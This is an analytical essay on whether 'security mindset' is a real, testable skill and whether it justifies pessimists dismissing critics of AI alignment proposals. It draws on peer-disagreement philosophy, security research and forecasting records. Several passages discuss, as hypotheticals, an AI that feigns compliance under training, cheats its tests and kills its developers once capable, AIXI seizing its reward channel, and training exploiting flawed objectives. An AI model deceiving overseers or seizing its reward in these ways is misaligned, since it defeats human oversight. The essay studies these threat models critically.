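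Elga's main argument is that favouring your own judgment over an equal's leads to absurd results. Two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races compare verdicts on a long series of them, without ever learning who won. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after enough races she would be almost certain that she is the better judge, having learned nothing except that they disagree. I think Elga is right that this is absurd. Someone reasons the same way if she starts out regarding the critics as her equals, then concludes that they lack security mindset because they keep approving proposals that look doomed to her.

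Elga does allow her to discount a critic on other grounds. If I know that my friend, unlike me, can't think straight in hot weather, and we disagree on a hot day, I can be fairly confident that the mistake is his. Likewise, she could discount a critic who failed a test of security mindset, provided the test didn't depend on what he thought of the proposal.

Christensen also shows that repeated disagreement can count against someone without breaking his principle. Suppose 99% of almanacs are correct 98% of the time, and the other 1% are correct 1% of the time. I have good reason to think mine is one of the reliable ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, my confidence in that entry should fall sharply (to about 60%, if the entries are yes-or-no claims and the errors are independent). But if his contradicts mine on seventeen unrelated entries in a row, his is nearly certain to be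 a bad one, because two good almanacs would almost never disagree that often, and I can go back to trusting mine. The case of a single critic who disputes ten proposals has much the same structure.

This reasoning works only because I began with better evidence about my almanac than about the other person's. For example, I might have bought mine from a reputable publisher. Christensen stresses that the rarity of bad almanacs wouldn't be enough, since it applies equally to both of us. For security mindset, the equivalent would be a record of correct verdicts or some other sign of skill that the critic could accept. Feeling that my own ideas are deep isn't such a sign, because the other person may feel the same about theirs.

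Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks that the equal weight view makes it too hard to discover that someone is a poor judge. He describes a seminar in which a fellow student seems sensible at the first meeting. Over the term, the student defends his views with what look like flimsy arguments and answers objections badly. By the end you no longer regard him as your equal, and your only evidence is how he handled the questions you disagreed on. Kelly thinks changing your mind about him in this way can be perfectly rational if the arguments really were flimsy, but not if you were too dogmatic to appreciate them. He admits that the two cases may feel the same to you.

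On Kelly's total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. He accepts Elga's objection to always favouring oneself in a disagreement, but he never proposed that policy. The total evidence will sometimes show that the other person made the mistake and sometimes that you did.

Kelly's argument is the best philosophical support that a defender of security mindset is likely to find, and I think it is sound but limited. If Coral has read a critic's arguments and they are bad, she may lower her opinion of the critic. But she can then explain what is wrong with the arguments, and a reader who follows her explanation can reject them without being told that the critic lacks security mindset. A reader who can't follow either side gets little help from Kelly, because he can't tell good reasons from dogmatism.

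Kelly also argues that even someone who is right shouldn't ignore everyone else. He imagines a mathematician who shows a valid proof to one colleague after another, making sure they don't influence each other. Each declares it unsound. Kelly says she should become less confident. He reasons that even the first colleague's verdict must have counted for something, because otherwise she could have entered each later office as certain as she was at the start.

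He also insists that the number of people who agree means little unless they reached their views independently. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between truths of meaning and truths of fact), while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen didn't believe that each group had reached its view by reasoning alone. The same problem arises with alignment researchers who learned the subject from the same few colleagues or essays, whether they think a proposal will fail or work.

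A defender might object that the gap between pessimists and their critics is too wide for these arguments to apply. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and most related questions, including whether people have souls and what rights they have. If Ann sets aside everything in dispute, she has no settled opinion about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view does not clearly require her to defer. Christensen's example is a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. He argues that disagreement should change my view only to the extent that I have independent reason to trust the other person's judgment, and I have almost none for the man in the hat.

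But if a pessimist can discount a critic because their outlooks are so far apart, the critic can discount her for the same reason. The difference in outlook is a reason for her to give his verdict less weight, but it doesn't show that he lacks a skill. That reason also weakens as they find more common ground.

### Agents who trust whoever agrees with them

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows how reliable each kind of speaker is. Usually people have to estimate this as they go. This is like a psychology experiment in which you work out which of two urns someone is drawing balls from, except that you don't know how many red balls each urn holds and you may be mistaking red for blue. One tempting method is to trust a source more when it agrees with what you already believe.

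*Knowledge through social networks* describes a simulation of agents trying to find out whether a single claim is true. At any step they may receive evidence from the world or from one another, and a source can assert the claim, deny it or stay silent. Each agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and the new belief determines what it tells the others at the next step. One kind of agent also trusts a source more when its report matches the agent's current belief, and less when it doesn't. The simulation compares this agent with a simpler one that always assumes every source is right 66% of the time. Both treat their sources as independent, although agents who talk to one another are not.

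Merdes (2018) published the code for a related model, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, with a short statement of results. According to that statement, judging sources by one's own expectations fails systematically under unfavourable conditions, but can do better than a fixed guess about reliability if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compared this method with outcome-based updating, which judges a source by how things turned out. They found that agents who misjudge their evidence still reach accurate beliefs under some conditions, while under others no strategy helps.

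There is more than one way to build such an agent. Merdes, Von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared the best-known formal models of source reliability and found that they behaved in surprisingly similar ways, with some relevant differences.

These agents are much simpler than people, so the simulations don't show how anyone in the alignment debate behaves. But the general result fits the reviewer's case. Suppose she is 80% sure the proposal would fail, but it would in fact work. Skilled people will tell her so 90% of the time and unskilled people only 50% of the time, so at first she will lower her opinion of skilled people more often than of unskilled people. If her initial view is correct, the same habit helps her find good advisers. She can't tell whether it is correct by looking at who agrees with her.

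### An exchange with several explanations

Yudkowsky made this kind of inference in a written discussion with Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He described developers who train an AI not to plot against them while it is still weak enough for them to catch it. They try one training method after another until the AI also passes a harder check, and it kills them once it is more capable. He complained that even in 2020 nobody else in AI safety was producing analysis like this, and concluded from this that the rest of the field was worse than the better science fiction writers at even shallow thinking about adversaries.

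One commenter thought the criticism might be fair, but pointed out that most people in the field weren't attempting this sort of analysis, and that no MIRI technical paper he knew of attempted it either. If Yudkowsky's own institute rarely published such analysis, its absence elsewhere is poor evidence that other people couldn't produce it. The commenter suggested that people might instead lack the courage to work on the problems that matter. Someone else doubted this, and thought it more likely that they had never honestly searched for the hard problems.

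Another commenter traced the disagreement to a premise. Yudkowsky believes that capable AI systems tend strongly to pursue goals by whatever means work, so training that makes a weak system accept correction will suddenly stop working in a stronger one. Most safety researchers either haven't heard the argument for this or don't accept it. They expect the training to keep working if they scale up carefully and test as they go. On this account, they know that an AI trying to kill them would cheat on its tests, but they don't expect to have built one.

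The earlier calculation assumed that skilled people call a doomed proposal workable only 10% of the time. If many skilled people reject Yudkowsky's premise, the figure could be much higher. At 40%, with everything else unchanged, dissent doesn't change the probability that the dissenter has the skill. The reviewer's confidence that the proposal will fail should still drop, from 80% to 77%.

The same commenter suggested testing the explanations by asking alignment researchers to *assume* that the training may fail as the system grows more capable and that the AI may then plot against them, and to say how their checks could go wrong. The commenter predicted that they would give much the same answer as Yudkowsky, but offered no data. If they gave that answer, they would show that they can imagine the attack, which is what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. If they couldn't, his diagnosis would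 seem much more plausible.

A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly reply that relying on the training to keep working is itself an unexamined assumption, and that guarding against such assumptions is the harder half of security mindset. That may be true of researchers who have never considered the question, but it is less convincing about someone who has heard the argument and gives reasons for rejecting it. The defender can count that rejection as a lack of skill only by assuming that the argument is correct, which is the point in dispute.

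## Can the skill be identified without asking what someone thinks about AI?

The defender could avoid assuming his own conclusion if both sides had first taken a test of security mindset that had nothing to do with AI. Such a test would be an independent criterion, a way to identify who has the skill without checking whether they agree with the disputed verdict. Computer security is the obvious place to look for one, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of the attacker.

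### What security professionals report

Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset: characteristics, development, and consequences*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset after hearing a minimal description of it. They looked for recurring themes and concluded that the mindset has three connected aspects: monitoring for anomalies, investigating whether they reveal a flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters. In Schneier's ant farm story, monitoring is noticing that the company would post ants to any address, investigating would be finding out whether the company checks who is asking, and evaluating would be deciding whether unwanted ants are a problem worth addressing.

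The three aspects develop in different ways, which suggests someone could be strong in one and weak in another. A person who is good at spotting oddities but bad at judging their importance would find something wrong with every alignment proposal, including any that would work.

The study can't show who has the skill, because the interviewees judged that for themselves. Amber asks Coral how she knows she has it, and the same question applies to all 21 interviewees. Besides benefits, they mentioned pressure on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. People who only wanted to flatter themselves might have left those problems out, but a general tendency to worry would produce the same complaints.

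Surveys give little support to the idea of a single mindset. Pumphrey (2014), in *Mr. Hyde or Dr. Jekyll?*, surveyed 330 information security professionals and used latent class analysis to group them by the pattern of their answers. He found six mindsets. About 52% of respondents had the most common one, which he takes as a sign that the field is fairly uniform, though the rest were spread over the other five. Creativity, competitiveness and morality influenced which group a person fell into. But the groups describe how people approach the job, from aggressively pursuing an intruder to watching the monitoring software and reporting to management. They don't show who is best at finding flaws.

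Some security educators have abandoned the idea of a single security mindset. They see little evidence that one attitude lets a person think like an attacker, and would rather teach several mindsets, each suited to a particular role in developing a system.

The mindset may also be less rare than Coral thinks. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* examines posts on two question-and-answer sites and finds developers questioning assumptions, thinking adversarially and considering how the parts of a system interact. But people who choose to discuss phishing probably care more about security than most developers do, and describing an attack in a post is closer to ordinary paranoia than to the harder half of the skill.

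The clearest support for a quality distinct from technical knowledge comes from users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Are You Sure?* (2026) compares users who were easily caught out with users who were not, and attributes the difference to the second group's existing habit of scepticism. It calls this habit a security mindset and says it is not about technical knowledge. One IT professional, for example, had security concerns about the agents but was impressed by how much manual work they saved. However, a user who distrusted everything an agent did would also be hard to catch out, without being any better than others at telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

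### Tests and courses

Cybersecurity exams at least have right answers. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes two, the second harder than the first. The designers believe adversarial thinking is the core of cybersecurity, and they built both tests around five concepts chosen through Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. Poulsen, Herman and colleagues evaluated the first test in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, using answers from 354 students at 29 colleges and universities. Herman, Huang and colleagues evaluated the harder test in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment*, using answers from 193 students at seven institutions.

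These tests could show whether a person understands how attackers exploit trust and information, and opinions about AI don't affect the score. But the tests have trouble measuring the harder half of security mindset, which consists largely of noticing unstated assumptions. When the designers struggled to give a question a single best answer, they found that it helped most to add details clarifying the assumptions and the adversary. Those details make the exam fairer, but they also give students some of the assumptions they would otherwise have to notice themselves.

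Another method is to ask developers to rate themselves on a list of security tasks, since confidence goes along with skill in some other fields. This may help compare the average student before and after a course, but it is a poor way to pick out individuals, because Mr. Topaz would presumably give himself high marks.

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes experiments that come closer to providing an independent criterion. Skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Before they started, they completed the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, a scale of general willingness to take risks, and two measures of how well they resist being swayed by the way a choice is worded. The researchers therefore recorded each person's traits before anyone knew how the attack would go, as such a criterion requires.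 But the scales measure general tendencies, and all the participants were already skilled. To test the general claim, researchers would need to add ordinary programmers of similar intelligence and see who found the flaws.

Teaching could also provide evidence, since a skill that most students can learn in a term isn't a rare gift. Schneier's essay describes the security reviews that Kohno's students wrote, but it gives no scores from before and after the course. The student who noticed how easily the dealership handed over her car might have noticed it without the course. To test whether the course helps, an instructor could ask students to review one unfamiliar system in the first week and another in the last, and have graders who don't know which week each review came from count the real flaws and the false alarms. Giving the same two reviews to a class studying something else would show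 how much students improve just from doing the task twice.

Maxwell, the student who objected to Yudkowsky's account of the mindset as innate, noticed that much of the case for it rested on Schneier's remark that the mindset is hard to teach. In a comment on MIRI's first dialogue, he pointed out that Schneier seemed mostly to teach government and law, and asked why he himself was reading the dialogue instead of the materials for Kohno's course. He also reported that practice had made him dramatically better at finding bugs. He writes a whole program slowly without running it, reads it over and fixes every error he can find, and only then tests it to see how many he missed. This is one person's self-report, but anyone who tries the exercise can count the errors they missed.

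### What people who know the work say

The most upvoted comment on the same dialogue came from daozaich, who had worked as a security consultant and researcher. According to daozaich, the mindset means going straight to the ways a design can fail and its trade-offs, helped by a good intuition for what is impossible. The comment applies this to password logins, including the usual practice of storing hashes on the server, which was Coral's example of a deeper solution.

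A system that hashes passwords still relies on several assumptions. A thief who copies the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machine, where no server slows him down, and daozaich thinks any user whose password has less than 80 bits of entropy should then feel uncomfortable. The passwords in Coral's exercise had 50 bits. The user also still sends the password itself to the server at each login, so a fake website or anyone who can read the server's memory can collect it.

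In the design daozaich prefers, the browser uses the password to generate a pair of matching keys and sends the server only the public one. After the server proves its identity, the browser proves that it holds the private key without revealing it, so a fake site learns nothing it can reuse. In Coral's terms, this removes further assumptions from the safety story. What looks like the deep solution at one level of experience may therefore look incomplete at the next, which fits a continuum of skill better than a division into two kinds of mind.

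In the comment, daozaich also says that the criticisms came from aesthetics and intuition, and calls the attack scenarios "post-hoc rationalizations (still true)". This is the best evidence in the thread for something like the ability Coral describes, which a person can use without being able to explain it. But daozaich then wrote the scenarios down, so another engineer can try each of them. A similar intuition about alignment proposals is harder to test, because many of the predicted failures would only happen in systems that nobody has built.

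Hardly any website uses the better design, and daozaich had meant to blame poor coordination between browser makers and websites, along with an industry that makes money by certifying sites. That would have supported Maxwell's view that incentives explain most insecure software. Then daozaich noticed that OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, also handles passwords the old way. Browser makers don't control OpenSSH, so this explanation is incomplete.

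Coral says that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, because a crash proves that they were wrong about how the system works. In a later comment posted by a friend, an OpenBSD enthusiast corrects her, saying that the system often crashes on purpose. It arranges its core differently each time it starts, so an attacker who guesses wrong and causes a crash has to begin again. Programs can also declare in advance which system functions they need, and OpenBSD kills any program that tries to use another.

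Coral's principle still holds, since a deliberate crash is a way of stopping as soon as an assumption turns out to be false. But her example was wrong, and noticing the error required knowledge of the system. Another commenter had suggested years earlier that objections to particular details are typical of ordinary paranoids. By that standard, the OpenBSD enthusiast's correction would have shown that he lacked the deeper skill, even though he made it because he knew more about the subject.

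Maxwell guesses that ordinary paranoia and the deeper kind lie on a continuum, and that much of what looks like a lack of talent is a lack of attention. At one company where he worked, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe version required for web pages. Anybody could have found the mistake by searching the code for that function, but nobody did. Heartbleed was a notorious bug that let attackers read servers' memory. Maxwell suspects that a competent programmer would find it, given some time, if shown the code that contained it and told there was a vulnerability there.

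Researchers could test that last guess by giving the same flawed code to ordinary programmers and to people with a record of finding vulnerabilities, and telling half of each group that the code contains a flaw. If the hint closed most of the gap between the groups, the experts' advantage would lie mainly in knowing when to look. If it didn't, Coral's view would gain support.

### How unevenly people find flaws

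Records of who found which vulnerability may not settle whether the skill is rare. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A defender of the general claim would expect a few people to account for a large share of the reports, but this could happen even if everyone were equally good.

Suppose that 1,000 bug hunters each find one flaw per 100 hours of work. If ten of them work 2,000 hours a year and the other 990 work ten hours a year, the ten will find 200 flaws a year and the rest will find 99. So 1% of the hunters will find two-thirds of the flaws, even though all 1,000 are equally skilled. Better tools or access to more rewarding targets would have a similar effect.

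Real differences in skill could also produce a lopsided record even if people don't divide into two kinds. If ability varies smoothly, as height does, and the remaining flaws are hard to find, only people near the top will find any. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people the same programs and the same number of hours, then repeat the test with different programs. They would then check whether the same people stayed ahead after accounting for experience and intelligence.

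Failures are no easier to count. A commenter on MIRI's first dialogue was surprised that the mistake in Felten's donotreply.com example was so widespread, since it looked easy to foresee. Another replied that the mistake must have been harder to foresee than it seems now. A third pointed out that even if only 0.01% of the people who could make the mistake did, a lot of email would still end up at that address. Widespread damage can come from a small minority of careless people, so it doesn't show that most people lack the skill.

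### Are good attackers pessimistic about AI?

Suppose researchers identified people with security mindset by their results. If the skill reveals why alignment proposals will fail, these people should be more pessimistic about alignment than comparable experts who have considered the same arguments.

A survey would need to compare security professionals with one another, not just with other engineers. Security professionals may have a response bias, meaning a tendency to say "this will fail" about any proposal. That habit is useful at work if most of the designs they see have holes, but it would make them pessimistic about alignment whether or not they understood it. If those with the best records were also the most pessimistic about AI, and their colleagues with ordinary records were not, a bias shared by the whole profession couldn't explain the difference.

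Finding no difference between the experts and everyone else would not immediately refute the defender either, since he could say that the experts had never looked hard at the problem. Researchers could then give the experts a few alignment proposals and a week to study them. If the experts who were best at finding flaws still judged the proposals much as everyone else did, it would be hard to maintain that security mindset is what separates Yudkowsky from his critics.

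Individual opinions can't replace such a survey, but Schneier's is interesting because Coral treats him as the model of the skill. In 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later he wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, and that he had taken the statement to mean people should take the risk seriously without panicking. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences of machine-learning systems, wrote in 2025 that he was very uncertain how capable language models would become, which is a different question from whether anyone could control them.

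Anyone who claims that people with security mindset will see the danger for themselves must explain why Schneier didn't, though his view doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong. They could say that the skill has to be combined with detailed knowledge of AI. This is plausible, but then disagreement may come from a difference in knowledge, and an appeal to security mindset alone isn't enough to dismiss a critic who knows a great deal about AI.

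### Does skill with software carry over?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has criticised Yudkowsky's case for doom, argues that training a neural network is unlike defending a system against an adversary. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each making its outputs slightly better by some measure, and nothing in this process is trying to defeat the developers. A network that makes a mistake on one input in a billion may be good enough for most purposes, whereas a login system with one such input is broken as soon as an attacker finds it. Someone whose instincts come from security may therefore demand a guarantee against the worst case when good average behaviour would be enough.

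One reply is that the trained system may become the adversary. If it can plan and has goals its makers didn't intend, it can search for the rare situation in which their safeguards fail, so good behaviour on average offers little protection. A second reply is that training itself searches for whatever scores well, even if the system isn't hostile. If the measure of success has a flaw, training may find it, as Coral's point about optimization and Hay's objection to AIXI both suggest.

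Pope's side can answer that the first reply assumes training has already gone wrong. Whether training tends to produce systems with hostile goals is a question about neural networks, and experience breaking into computers doesn't obviously help answer it. The second reply is harder to dismiss, but a flaw in the measure of success may lead only to a system that does its job badly, which its makers can notice and correct.

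These two questions carry very different weight in a forecast. Leaving aside other ways that things could go wrong,

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{hostile}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{hostile})$$

where the last term is the chance that the safeguards fail if the system is hostile. Two people with excellent security mindset might agree that a hostile system would get past the safeguards 90% of the time. If one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that training produces such a system, she should put the chance of disaster at 9%. If the other thinks the chance is 80%, he should say 72%. A test of security skill could give us a reason to trust them both about the safeguards, but their disagreement is entirely about training.

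## What track record has been asked for, and what record exists?

In at least one text, defenders of security mindset name a record that could count against them, although critics often say they name none. In Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset, last updated in August 2017, Yudkowsky and others advise readers to ask any self-described AI safety expert which structural flaws they have found in proposed solutions. They also advise asking whether the expert has done this in a "crisp domain", where others can be certain the flaw is real without having to judge a verbal argument.

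Passing this test does not depend on whether someone expects AI to cause disaster, and the people whose skill is in question proposed it themselves.

### "Show me what you've broken"

The advice is adapted from Schneier, who says that anyone can invent a security system that they can't break themselves. He wants to know what a person has broken before he gives any weight to their opinion that a system is secure. Arbital also quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a cipher that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

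Arbital's main example of a flaw worth finding is Nick Hay's discovery that Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, would seize its own reward channel. This makes a good credential because Hutter had written AIXI down as a formula, so anyone can work out what the agent would do, including people who dislike the conclusion. If he had described the agent only in words, he could have answered that he didn't mean it to do that.

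In a second example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI motivated to compress its sensory data better would do science and make art. The idea has some appeal, since a person who discovers a law of nature can describe many observations briefly. But the AI could improve its compression far more by building a device that sends it an encrypted stream of zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks like incompressible noise until the key arrives, when the AI can compress it to almost nothing. The AI could repeat this indefinitely without learning anything about the world.

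Both flaws are real, and verifying them takes no special talent. Arbital sets the standard but doesn't compile anyone's record. It credits the AIXI discovery to Hay, who had spent the summer working with Yudkowsky and two others. The discovery may be evidence that Hay had the skill, or that he learned it from his colleagues, but it doesn't show how many such flaws Yudkowsky himself has found.

The test also counts only successes, so it doesn't measure how often someone raises false alarms. This matters less in a crisp domain, where other people can expose a false alarm by checking it, but it matters a good deal for proposals written in ordinary prose. Arbital concedes that even the most competent researcher may be unable to prove a flaw in a vague proposal.

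How well a formal result applies to a practical proposal depends on what the formula leaves out. A story on Arbital, written for designers, illustrates this. A man builds a password checker and proves mathematically that it only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". His proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer, and a cryptographer tells him that she can probably extract the password by timing it. The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right letter. With enough guesses, she can recover the whole password.

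Critics can make the same mistake as designers. Hay's argument is correct about AIXI, which is defined to maximize reward and couldn't run on any real computer. Developers also use rewards to train neural networks, but whether such a network ends up *wanting* reward is an empirical question that can't be settled from Hutter's formula. A plan such as Google DeepMind's for AGI safety depends on many facts of this kind. Someone with several finds like Hay's has shown that they can see what a specification implies, but not yet that they can predict what training will produce.

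### Demonstrations and ghosts

Computer security has a blunter version of Schneier's rule, "POC or GTFO", which means roughly "show us a proof of concept or go away". In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the LessWrong user lc argues that alignment needs something similar, because people give too much credit to those who predict failure.

If a security researcher warns that an attack is possible and it happens, people remember that he was right. If it never happens, they forget the warning within three years. Someone who correctly says that the attack isn't worth worrying about gets no credit, because this seems obvious afterwards. So researchers have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong. Suppose a critic with no special insight lists 20 independent ways for a system to fail, each with a 10% chance of happening. People will quote any failure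 he listed that happens, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

According to lc, incentives make this worse because alarming predictions raise security researchers' pay and give journalists a story, though he says the alignment researchers he has met seem extraordinarily sincere. He also thinks unskilled attackers are bad at imagining what defenders will do. Beginners, he says, are often shocked by how many of their attacks almost work but fail because of a detail that a competent engineer thought of first. He calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for when a player doesn't understand a complicated position and starts defending against threats that aren't there.

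Demonstrating that a danger is real can distinguish a person with security mindset from a person who imagines dangers. Without a demonstration, the two may be hard to tell apart, because both will report dangers that nobody else has noticed and both may feel that other people lack their vigilance.

In lc's main example, a man who once heard about memory bugs at a party warns the programmer of fingerd, a network service, that someone might take over the machine by sending it a hostile message. He guesses that an oversized message would overwrite the program's instructions. The programmer agrees to make those instructions read-only, but this blocks an attack that normally can't happen, and years later most of the internet goes down.

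Then lc retells the story, but this time the programmer demands a demonstration. After eight weeks the man returns with a working attack on a sample program that sets aside 64 bytes for a password and never checks the password's length. A long enough password runs past that space and overwrites an address 800 bytes further on, which tells the program where to go next. The attacker can replace this address with the location of instructions hidden in the password. The man was right that there was a problem, but wrong about how the attack would work. He and the programmer now agree to forbid the machine from running anything stored in that part of memory.

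This is a better defence, but in lc's story it fails too, because a later attacker strings together fragments of code already in the program. lc says neither man has security mindset, because someone who had it would have changed the programming language or its compiler to make the whole class of bug impossible. So lc accepts that the skill exists but still wants demonstrations. The example also gives Yudkowsky some support, since the two men blocked the attack they had seen and remained exposed to the next one.

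The obvious reply is that nobody can safely demonstrate the failure that worries Yudkowsky most. One reviewer of lc's post wrote that he wouldn't want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, but he thought the field had improved by relying more on experiments. He suggested softening the slogan so that people without a demonstration would only have to admit they are unsure.

That seems right, but it excuses less than it may appear to. Under the rule as lc describes it, a demonstration on a toy program counts, and Hay's argument about AIXI was a harmless demonstration of that kind. A critic who says that a training method will teach an AI to hide its goals can often build a small model in which this happens, or say what result in a small model would prove him wrong. Only the last step, in which a system too powerful to stop kills people, can't be demonstrated this way.

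### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Several people have tried to score prominent pessimists, mostly Yudkowsky, on their forecasts. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He lists six examples of what he considers Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

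Two of Garfinkel's examples are clearly wrong predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001, he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The other examples depend more on the reader's judgement. For instance, Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk had important gaps and didn't justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that he recalls believing in at the time.

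Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. In later comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that he had chosen the ones that first came to mind after reading old essays and mailing lists. He conceded that his main conclusion needed more support than he had given it. He didn't count Yudkowsky's successes, so we can't use his list to estimate how often Yudkowsky is right. But the list does show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong before about an approaching technological catastrophe.

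Zimmermann's cipher is a reason not to give too much weight to mistakes people made as students. Garfinkel answers that the nanotechnology forecast matters more than a bad school essay, because Yudkowsky spent years of his life acting on the forecast and helped found an institute because of it, and because it closely resembles what he now says about AI.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, objected to Garfinkel's method. He wrote that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims, and that for someone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take Yudkowsky's general outlook more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker's *probabilities* may not deserve unusual weight.

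The difference can be very large in practice. Another commenter pointed out that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, that work matters in more than half of cases. Security mindset, as its defenders describe it, includes both of the abilities that Garfinkel separates: the originality to notice a flaw that everyone else has missed, and the calibration to judge how likely that flaw is to make the plan fail. Ngo's defence of Yudkowsky mainly supports the claim to originality.

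The most systematic comparison is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). It revisits a debate that Yudkowsky began in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. It takes its predictions from one 700-page collection of the debate, to avoid picking favourable examples, and compares how surprised each man's readers would have been by later events.

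| Question in the debate | Whose view held up better by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Will AI arrive before digital copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought so, though both men were very unsure of the dates |
| Will AI systems find it easy to share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Will improvements to one AI project help the others? | Hanson, who said yes |
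| Do clever algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Can a well-designed AI do without the knowledge people have built up? | Unclear |

The comparison concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", but that weighting the topics differently could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky's largest error was about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The estimate could still prove true, but anyone who believed it would have been astonished by the following years, when the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months.

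Three wins to two is as close to a tie as five questions allow, so the result is weak evidence about which man is the better forecaster. The comparison is more useful as a warning about memory. Yudkowsky has claimed that he did better than Hanson. He recalled arguing that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, which he took as a hint that simple AI systems would also handle many kinds of task. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the collection for this argument and couldn't find it. Some readers thought the paper had misread Hanson. A prediction can't be scored if careful readers can't agree on what it was.

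None of the questions in the table is about whether a particular alignment proposal would work. They bear on this indirectly, because many proposals assume that developers will have time to test and fix their systems, and those proposals would probably fail if one AI could overtake the world in a week. But predicting how fast a technology will advance and finding the flaw in a safety plan are different tasks, and a person could be good at only one of them.

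The same is true of Yudkowsky's dispute with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano inherited Hanson's side of the argument and revisited some of Hanson's points in a 2018 post. Yudkowsky and Christiano also bet on how well AI would do in mathematics olympiads. The bet is much easier to settle than a 700-page debate, and the winner deserves credit for judging the pace of progress better. But winning it doesn't show whether he would notice that a safeguard was going to fail.

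The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has compared forecasters who are concerned about AI with those who are sceptical. Even if one group proved much more accurate, this wouldn't show that any particular member has good judgment, since a group's average can combine very good and very bad judges.

### Ngo asks for predictions

In a long written conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether the theory Yudkowsky relied on, expected utility theory, ought to have a track record. The theory describes an agent that weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it, then picks the action with the best total. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI systems to behave roughly like this, which is one of his main reasons for thinking they will be hard to control.

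Ngo asked for successful predictions as evidence. Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes plenty, but that people don't count them because common sense already predicted the same things. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, but nobody is impressed, because everyone already knew it. Similarly, his theory predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

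Ngo thought this was too easy. He argued that if we can use a theory to predict what superintelligent machines will do, we should also be able to use it to predict something surprising that we can check now. His example was probability theory, a simple idea that led to many novel results, such as most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which seemed to him an easy and invalid way to claim success.

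Ngo's best argument was that people who fit a theory to facts they already know tend to overestimate how well it fits, and that predictions made in advance are the most reliable protection science has found against this error. Yudkowsky didn't deny the danger. He said he would love to have detailed advance predictions, but there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and everyone had already seen both. He argued that refusing to reason from them would mean relying on some other theory without admitting it. He said he allowed for the weakness of his evidence by being less confident than he would be about thermodynamics.

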